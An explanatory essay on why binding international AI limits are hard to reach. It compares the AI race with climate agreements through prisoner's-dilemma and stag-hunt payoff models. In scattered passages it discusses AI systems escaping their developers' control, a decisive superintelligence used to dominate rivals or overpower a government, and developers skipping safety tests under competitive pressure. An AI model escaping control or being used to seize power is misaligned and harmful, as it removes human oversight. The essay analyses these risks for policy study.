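# Why Binding International Limits on AI Are Hard to Reach: The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Record of Climate Agreements

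## The games, the commons and the two problems compared

A binding international limit on artificial intelligence would legally require states to restrict AI development on their territory, with some consequence for states that did not comply. It could, for example, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single system. No treaty in force sets such a limit on the most capable systems. Yet most heads of the leading Western AI companies have called AI takeover a real concern, and several signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

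The usual explanation for this gap comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. On this account, all the developers might prefer a slower race, but each would gain by pressing ahead whatever the others did. Climate change is the standard comparison because emissions pose a similar problem and states have negotiated over them for decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for an AI safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024 and asked, "How have those climate treaties gone?" He thought climate change was a much easier problem. The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him and disagrees.

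### Two games with nearly the same payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in early 1950, and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers sit in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Whatever the other does, each robber does better by confessing, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

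Two countries, A and B, now take the place of the prisoners, and each chooses between restraint and carrying on. In this example, a country that chooses restraint loses 3 units, but its restraint also gives 2 units to each country, itself included. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
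| **A carries on** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists have names for the four payoffs. A country gets the temptation (2) if it carries on while the other holds back, the reward (1) if both hold back, the punishment (0) if both carry on, and the sucker's payoff (−1) if it holds back alone. Any game whose payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest, is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact figures.

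If B holds back, A gets 2 by carrying on and 1 by holding back. If B carries on, A gets 0 by carrying on and −1 by holding back. Carrying on is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that does better whatever the other player does, and by symmetry it is B's too. Both carry on and get 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither country can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, since either country could move from 1 to 2 by carrying on.

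A's reasoning does not depend on what B will do, so reassurance from B does not change A's choice. Acting one after the other does not help either. David Hume described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Once the first farmer's harvest is in, he has no reason to help the second. The second foresees this and does not help the first, so both lose part of their crop.

If the reward for mutual cooperation exceeds the temptation to defect, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. In this game, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

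| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The best reply to a partner who hunts stag is to hunt stag (4 against 3), and the best reply to a partner who hunts hare is to hunt hare (3 against 0), so neither strategy is dominant. The game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they both hunt stag. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, A can expect 4p from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so hunting stag is worthwhile only when p is above 75 per cent. Two hunters who each put that probability at 50 per cent will both hunt hare, even though both would do better if they hunted stag together.

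Cooperation is harder in larger hunting parties. If ten hunters must all hold their places, and each is independently 90 per cent reliable, the chance that the other nine all do so is about 39 per cent. Raising that chance to 75 per cent would require each hunter to be about 97 per cent reliable. Moving in turn, which did not help Hume's farmers, solves the two-player stag hunt, because once the first hunter has visibly taken up position, the second has every reason to follow. Players in a stag hunt therefore need assurance that the others will cooperate, whereas solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. Writers on AI disagree about which of the two games the AI race resembles.

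### Ten countries and a pasture

The dilemma extends easily to more players. In a game with ten countries, for example, a country that practises restraint gives up 3.5, and each of the ten, including itself, gains 1.

| Other countries that restrain themselves | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

In every row, a country gets 2.5 more by carrying on than by holding back. A country that holds back gives up 3.5 and gets back only 1 of the 10 units of benefit it creates, because the other 9 go to its neighbours. So no country holds back and each gets 0, although each would get 6.5 if they all held back.

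The benefit here is a public good, which reaches everyone whether or not they contributed to it. Enjoying it without contributing is called free-riding, and the bottom row shows why it is appealing, since a lone free rider among nine restrained countries gets 9. Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons" is the best-known illustration of the same idea. Each herdsman on a shared pasture keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows.

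Countries have behaved much like this over emissions. A 1988 conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their own emissions by that much. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that none kept its pledge, and that by 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 per cent. He explains that a country cutting emissions alone bears the cost but gets little benefit, as in the table.

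### Why repetition helps, and when it stops helping

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats this year can expect retaliation the next. Suppose that in the two-country game, both sides hold back until either commits a breach, after which neither holds back again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Lasting restraint is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while a breach brings 2 at once and 0 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good as a breach if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least one half, so sufficiently patient countries can cooperate out of pure self-interest.

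The parties also have to notice breaches. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) derives a compliance condition for climate treaties in which the others detect and punish a breach only with probability q. With the figures above, δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). That is the familiar one half if detection is certain, 0.67 if the others catch one breach in two, and 0.8 if they catch one in four. If they catch none, no amount of patience is enough.

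The length of the punishment also matters. If cooperation breaks down for one round and then resumes, a breach benefits whoever commits it for any δ below 1. A two-round breakdown deters a breach once δ reaches about 0.62. But long punishments also hurt the punishers, who are therefore tempted to end the punishment early. A study published by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, gives this as a reason why a threat of endless punishment may not hold an agreement together.

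Punishments do work in international trade. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then drew up retaliatory tariffs on goods that included citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due, so the EU never imposed them. According to Barrett, trade punishments work because the injured party has an incentive to carry out the threat.

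Even under good conditions, repetition only makes cooperation possible. If each country expects the other to defect whatever happens, defecting is still its best reply. With δ at 0.9, two conditional cooperators get 10 each, an unconditional defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 2 and leaves it with −1, and two defectors get 0. These payoffs have the order of a stag hunt. Repetition has turned a problem of incentives into one of trust, which may partly explain why theory looks so much more hopeful than diplomacy. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2018), in *Transfers, self-enforcing agreements and climate cooperation*, remark that thirty years of climate talks show how badly the result that patient players can sustain cooperation carries over into practice.

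All of this depends on there being a next round. The weight δ can also reflect the probability that the game continues, and AI may differ from emissions here. Suppose a country values next year at 0.9 of this year, but there is an even chance that this year's race produces a system so powerful that its owner need not fear retaliation. The effective weight falls to 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint. A decisive win would probably raise the temptation as well. In general, restraint requires δ to be at least (temptation − reward)/(temptation − punishment), so if a successful breach brings 10 instead of 2, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

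In theory, if both players know for certain which round is the last, they will defect in every round. They will defect in the last one, so cooperating in the round before it earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In practice, people cooperate about as much in long games of known length as in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. If the AI race is decided in its last few rounds, cooperation could therefore fail when it matters most. How likely the race is to have a decisive round is disputed.

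### Law without an enforcer

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. Its model reduces these to two countries that choose once, at the same time, and that steer the companies inside them. This simplification obscures a difference between companies and governments. Two companies in one country may be caught in a dilemma, but their government can pass a law and fine whoever breaks it, whereas two governments have no authority above them that can do the same.

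Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. But a state can decline to join, and it can often leave. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was going to miss its target. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to join and to comply. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats the lack of a third-party enforcer as the essential feature of such treaties.

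Scholars disagree about whether it is harder to get countries to join an agreement or to get them to comply with it. Barrett (1998) argues in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that the constraint is deterring free riders from staying outside. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder, because a country that joins and then cheats continues to benefit from the others' restraint until they notice. Harstad's concern seems more pressing for AI, which a state might develop in secret.

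A binding agreement has a legal status that a voluntary pledge lacks, but that status does not determine how much the agreement changes what countries do. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and by 2008 all of them had complied with it, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. Under Barrett's test, a treaty must attract participants, demand substantial cuts and get the participants to comply.

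Most of the evidence comes from three agreements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and included the threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 placed legally binding caps on the emissions of industrialised countries, with an average cut of about 5 per cent for 2008 to 2012. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country and uses a method called pledge and review, in which each country sets its own target and reports on it, with no penalty for missing the target.

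### Where climate and AI part ways

In both AI and climate, an actor gains privately from something that may harm everybody, and no authority can order all the actors to stop. But even the climate problem involves more than free-riding. Barrett writes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that a country may be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will do the same, which is the stag hunter's worry.

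A larger difference is how much harm one holdout can do to the rest. In the ten-country example, nine restrained countries with one free rider among them still get 5.5 each, compared with 0 if nobody held back, so the treaty is worth having despite the free rider. The philosopher Philip Pettit described a worse kind of dilemma, in which a lone defector leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His example is disarmament, where one party that keeps its weapons can subjugate everyone who gave theirs up. An AI limit would be of this kind if the first country to build a vastly superior system could dominate the rest. Its members could not tolerate one capable holdout the way members of a climate treaty can, and they would have much stronger reasons to watch for one.

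AI also has far fewer players that matter. Nearly two hundred countries produce emissions, while companies in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, produce the most advanced AI. Having fewer parties to watch and persuade should help, though Barrett's 1998 model only partly supports this. In the model, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and for some problems even three are too many.

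The climate record is also short. Harstad counts only two global agreements to learn from, Kyoto and Paris, and considers them too few for a satisfactory understanding.

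## First view: the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Aschenbrenner's remark about climate treaties is a parenthesis in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that makes a longer argument about military power. A country with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all tasks, could put the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a century of military progress might then take less than a decade.

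Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. If AI systems take over AI research and speed it up sharply, he thinks a few months might be enough.

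### Why a treaty would not hold

Aschenbrenner thinks a government worried enough about AI to want a treaty would also understand how valuable the technology is, and that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. It would therefore be strongly tempted to attempt a "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence after promising to hold back, and every other country would know this.

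Aschenbrenner thinks arms control sometimes works. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads. If one had cheated by rushing to build more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI limit would be more like that world. A country that breaks an emissions pledge saves some money but gains no power to conquer others, which is presumably why he calls climate the easier problem.

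His claim covers only a close race around the time superintelligence arrives, and it combines two motives, wanting to get ahead and fearing that the other side will. A country driven only by fear would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, so the prisoner's dilemma depends on the desire to get ahead.

Hunter Ash made a related argument in 2026, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length before disputing it. Ash is not an AI safety advocate, but he accepts the advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument. He says nuclear deterrence works because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and any country that fires them expects retaliation. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all human mental work, building and firing are "the same action". If one side secretly builds an AGI and keeps it under control, it has already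 won, and its rival cannot respond by starting to build one. Ash concludes that a country that honours a ban gives up its means of defence. He allows an exception if the probability that AGI would destroy everyone is well above 50 per cent.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to draw a similar contrast with nuclear weapons. Suppose AGI is worth 50 to whichever country deploys it first and nothing to the other, and a country loses 1 by deploying it. There is an even chance that the system escapes control, in which case each country loses 100.

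| | System is safe | System escapes control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deploy first** | 49 | −101 | −26 |
| **Let the rival deploy** | 0 | −100 | −50 |

Deploying first loses on average, but by 24 less than letting the rival do it. If the catastrophe costs 1,000 instead of 100, the averages become −476 and −500, and the gap is still 24 because both countries suffer the catastrophe whoever deploys. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a country that does not strike keeps the peace and gets 0, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to strike. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which countries deploy despite expecting a loss, and shows that the range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

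This comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the first country does not. Tan justifies this by saying that the race is already under way. But if neither country ever deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −26. So the model explains why neither country would stop alone, but does not show whether they could stop together.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, began the formal literature on AI races. Abraham and colleagues describe its framework as foundational. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That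 AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill decides the race, and when µ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI would then be slightly more dangerous, so it also loses ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full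 safety if that figure is above 1.

When there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Each team has a one-in-two chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-two chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would expect 0.5. But either team could then gain ε by cutting its safety slightly, while losing only ε/2. Like the two prisoners, both teams therefore end up worse off than if they had both been careful.

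When µ is 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. In this case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

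Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when teams don't know their capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone knows everyone's capability, safety depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and doubling the lead doubles the safety.

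Knowing everything about one's rivals can still be safer than knowing only one's own capability if both enmity and µ are low. Armstrong and colleagues did not conclude that racing was inevitable, and they recommended building trust, merging teams and perhaps agreeing to leave the equilibrium.

The model gives teams no option of not building AI, so it shows how carelessly they might race but is little help in judging whether they could agree to stop. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), add that the model does not let teams adapt their strategies over time or account for how rewards and punishments might make them more careful.

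### No empty nets

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Ash explains in detail why the climate problem should be easier than the AI one. The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (July 2025) offers an explanation. It treats overfishing and climate change as prisoner's dilemmas that turn into stag hunts as the damage mounts. Boats that overfish eventually have nothing left to catch, so the reward for cheating shrinks. Fishing countries also deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats, and everyone can see when the fish are disappearing.

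According to the essay, none of this holds for the AGI race. AI capability does not run out with use, and the first country to reach AGI may extend its lead. In the most pessimistic models, the game has only one round. Outsiders can see little of a rival's progress or of safety failures in its laboratories. The essay ranks each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for the two players and for humanity. In a fishery that has reached the stag-hunt stage, cooperation scores 4 for both players and for humanity. In the AGI race, joint restraint scores 4 for humanity but only 3 for each player, because each would rather win alone.

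The climate half of this argument is too hopeful. A boat that overfishes damages its own future catch, but most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on other countries. In the ten-country example, a country that limits its emissions gives up 3.5 to provide a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If worsening damage doubled that benefit to 2, the country would still lose 1.5 by limiting its emissions. Free-riding would remain its best choice until its own share of the benefit exceeded 3.5. Severe damage could therefore make cooperation far more valuable while each country still did better by free-riding.

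The AI half of the argument depends heavily on a single decisive round. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that could arrive in any round and end the game. In their model, cooperation can be easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the ordinary returns from AI in the meantime count for more. The essay also concedes that the prize may be illusory if a country that races is likely to lose control of what it builds, but notes that even an illusory prize can drive a race if decision-makers believe in it.

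### What the loser stands to lose

The winner of an AI race, like the armed party in Pettit's disarmament example, might dominate those who held back, while a polluter only free-rides on others' restraint. Han and colleagues similarly write that research on climate disasters mostly deals with people's unwillingness to contribute to a shared target, whereas the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage over everyone else.

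The two-country game from earlier shows what difference this makes. In that game, a country that held back while the other carried on got −1. If losing the AI race meant domination, the figure might be −10. Suppose the two countries sign a treaty, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will cheat. Keeping the treaty is worth 0.8 on average in the original game, but −0.1 if losing means domination. An open race is worth 0. So a country might reasonably prefer an open race to an AI treaty that is 90 per cent reliable, even though it would sign an equally reliable treaty on emissions.

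How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the winner could dominate a country with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones that disable missiles before launch. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large AI lead could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) presents the opposite view, that an AI lead probably would not make this possible. If nuclear deterrence survives, the loser keeps some protection and may have time to catch up.

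Belief in a decisive prize could also lead to sabotage. In the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the dominant strategy for both. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse, and so does repetition, although it helped in the simple two-country game. Root finds that cumulative risks to both countries could eventually create conditions for cooperation.

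### Races within races

When someone in the industry argues that "they" will build superintelligence if "we" do not, "they" may be another company or another country. Tan gives several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to counter what he saw as the failings of OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has presented US-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

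Tan's model includes this kind of reasoning as a "saviour premium". Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the difference adds 10 to the developer's expected payoff from going first. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, the difference adds 100. Those who worry most about catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. Two developers can each believe that their own AGI is more likely to be safe, but at least one of them will be wrong.

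A government can regulate its own companies, but the companies cite the foreign rival as a reason not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that OpenAI opposed restrictions on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race against China. Governments reason the same way. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and *Please don't win the AI race* quotes the president promising that America would win.

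International competition therefore makes domestic regulation harder too. A company that would accept rules binding all its domestic competitors may still resist them if Chinese companies are exempt, and its government may agree.

### A wide lead as the remedy

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies get about two years ahead. They could then use part of the lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Once it was clear that China could not win, they would promise it non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. This sequence avoids the dilemma because the United States would not be relying on the restraint of a rival that could still win.

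Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar case. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly because they make far better chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. In Anthropic's view, Chinese companies had stayed within months of the frontier by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. It asked the US government to block all three and to promote American AI around the world.

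The paper also argues that if Chinese companies were close behind, American ones would feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would be more reluctant to regulate. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also claims that talks with China on safety would go best if the United States were far ahead. The point about pressure fits the 2013 model, in which the leader acts more safely the further ahead it is. However, Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

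Anthropic does not describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It also objects to the word "race", because it expects no point at which one side has won for good. Without such a point, countries could still punish cheating later, which makes the contest less like a one-round game.

A lead also gives a country only limited time for caution. In September 2026 Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. On that reasoning, a country with an 18-month lead can delay by at most 18 months in total, and each month of delay shortens that lead by a month. American policy has not followed the plan consistently either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his 2024 forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response he had expected.

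Critics reply that pursuing a lead provokes the rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" initially, and hopes that a generous deal would avert a last-ditch attack.

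Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race at all. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 about what China would do "if and when" its leaders recognized the importance of AGI, which suggests they had not yet joined the race he described. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* grants that a country can easily win a race nobody else is running, but asks what that country would do a year or two later, when the rival it had alarmed caught up.

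This objection also bears on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, neither an American lead nor American restraint would change China's choice. If China's effort depends on what it expects from the United States, the race may be closer to a stag hunt.

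## Second view: the race is a problem of trust

If a country's own AI system might destroy it, racing alone could be worse for that country than holding back together with its rivals. Some writers therefore think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes the point with simple games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons uses up 1 unit, and a side that arms alone takes the other's 10, for a net gain of 9. In what Grace calls the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and each builder loses 1 more, so nobody has a reason to build. Grace then supposes that powerful AI has an even chance of going well or badly. A lone builder would then either gain 9 or lose 11, an average loss of 1.

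| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by holding back and −6 by building.

Grace made these figures up, and the result depends on them. If the probability of catastrophe is q, building alone has an average payoff of 9 − 20q. When q is below 45 per cent, that payoff is positive and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When q is above 90 per cent, building is a mistake even if the rival builds too.

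People can race without a good reason to. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The paper also compares AI companies to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether they hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to want the biggest horse. Grace thinks it matters whether companies have a good reason to race, because people use "the race" to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss the idea of coordinating with rivals. Both arguments depend on incentives that really do reward racing.

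Readers who replied to *AI as a Trojan horse race* pointed out that each of Grace's cities endangers only itself, whereas a rival's AI would ruin everyone if uncontrolled and leave everyone else at the rival's mercy if well controlled. An earlier comparison, from Grace's 2023 article in *Time*, fits this shared danger better. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint and would be less careful. The readers' objections are good reasons not to be the only one holding back, but they don't justify racing against a rival that is holding back too.

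### How dangerous racing has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that the first side to build superintelligence settles the outcome for both. Let W be the value of winning and keeping control of the system, D the harm from a catastrophe, and q the probability that the winner loses control. Losing to a rival that keeps control gives a payoff of −W. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither builds, both get 0.

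A country that races against a pausing rival gets W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. On average it gets (1 − q)W − qD, whereas pausing would get it 0. So racing is worse than pausing when qD > (1 − q)W, or equivalently when q > W/(W + D).

Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, with W at 10 and D at 90. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10 per cent. These are a country's average payoffs on either side of it:

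| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0 | 0 |
| **Race while the rival pauses** | 5 | −10 |
| **Both race** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **Pause while the rival races** | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better to race whatever its rival does, even though both would rather pause together than race together. At 20 per cent, it becomes a stag hunt, in which a country does better to pause if its rival pauses (0 against −10) and to race if its rival races (−18 against −26).

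In this model, the threshold reaches the 50 per cent that Hunter Ash had in mind only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 per cent. Ash worried mainly about how bad losing the race would be, but according to the post, this does not affect the threshold.

But reaching the threshold only makes joint restraint possible. Right at the threshold, a country would have to be certain that its rival would pause. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is the better choice when p is above (1 − q)W/(qD). With the figures above, a country that sees an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe must be about 90 per cent sure that its rival will pause. At a 20 per cent risk it must be 44 per cent sure, and at a 50 per cent risk, 11 per cent sure.

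Ash's worry does matter here, because if losing meant a loss of 50 instead of 10, the game at 20 per cent would still be a stag hunt, but the confidence each side needed would rise from 44 to 71 per cent. The post concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part would be verification and assurance. Fudenberg and Koh have modelled a further problem, which is whether a country could notice a rival's secret advance in time to respond.

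### War, coups and stolen models

A state that races to build AI faces other risks besides losing control of a system. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states care most about their own survival and understand what is at stake. Under these assumptions, they argue, a state should be afraid to race.

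On these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals had not noticed how important the technology was, but then it would have no reason to race. It could also avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think a project that size would be very hard to hide. Finally, rivals might not attack if they thought they could win, but a race that close would leave no spare time for safety.

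They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they think a decisive advantage would make it more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so only a sudden jump in capability would leave them defenceless. That jump would also leave engineers little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people controlling it could use it to overpower their own government.

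These dangers add up. In the example with a 10 per cent threshold, a 5 per cent chance of losing control is too low to produce a stag hunt. If a lone racer also ran a separate 10 per cent risk of an equally ruinous war, the combined risk would be 14.5 per cent, which is enough to produce one.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these figures, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

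That seems too optimistic. In their example, a country that holds back alone is only 1 unit worse off than in an open race, even though they assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. If the figure for holding back alone were −50 instead of 0, the confidence required would be 86 per cent. Another of their examples also requires high confidence. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one.

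Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get to a stag hunt step by step, starting from payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept.

| | Supporter's view | Risks of a joint race added | Prize marked down | Benefits of cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Race alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Hold back alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

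Proponents of this view lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 partly because speed undermines safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems. Tests for dangerous behaviour also help little if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one. Other risks, such as misuse or a preventive war, require laws and political agreements, which take time.

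They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Most observers rate AI companies' security at two or three on a scale where level five means that a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

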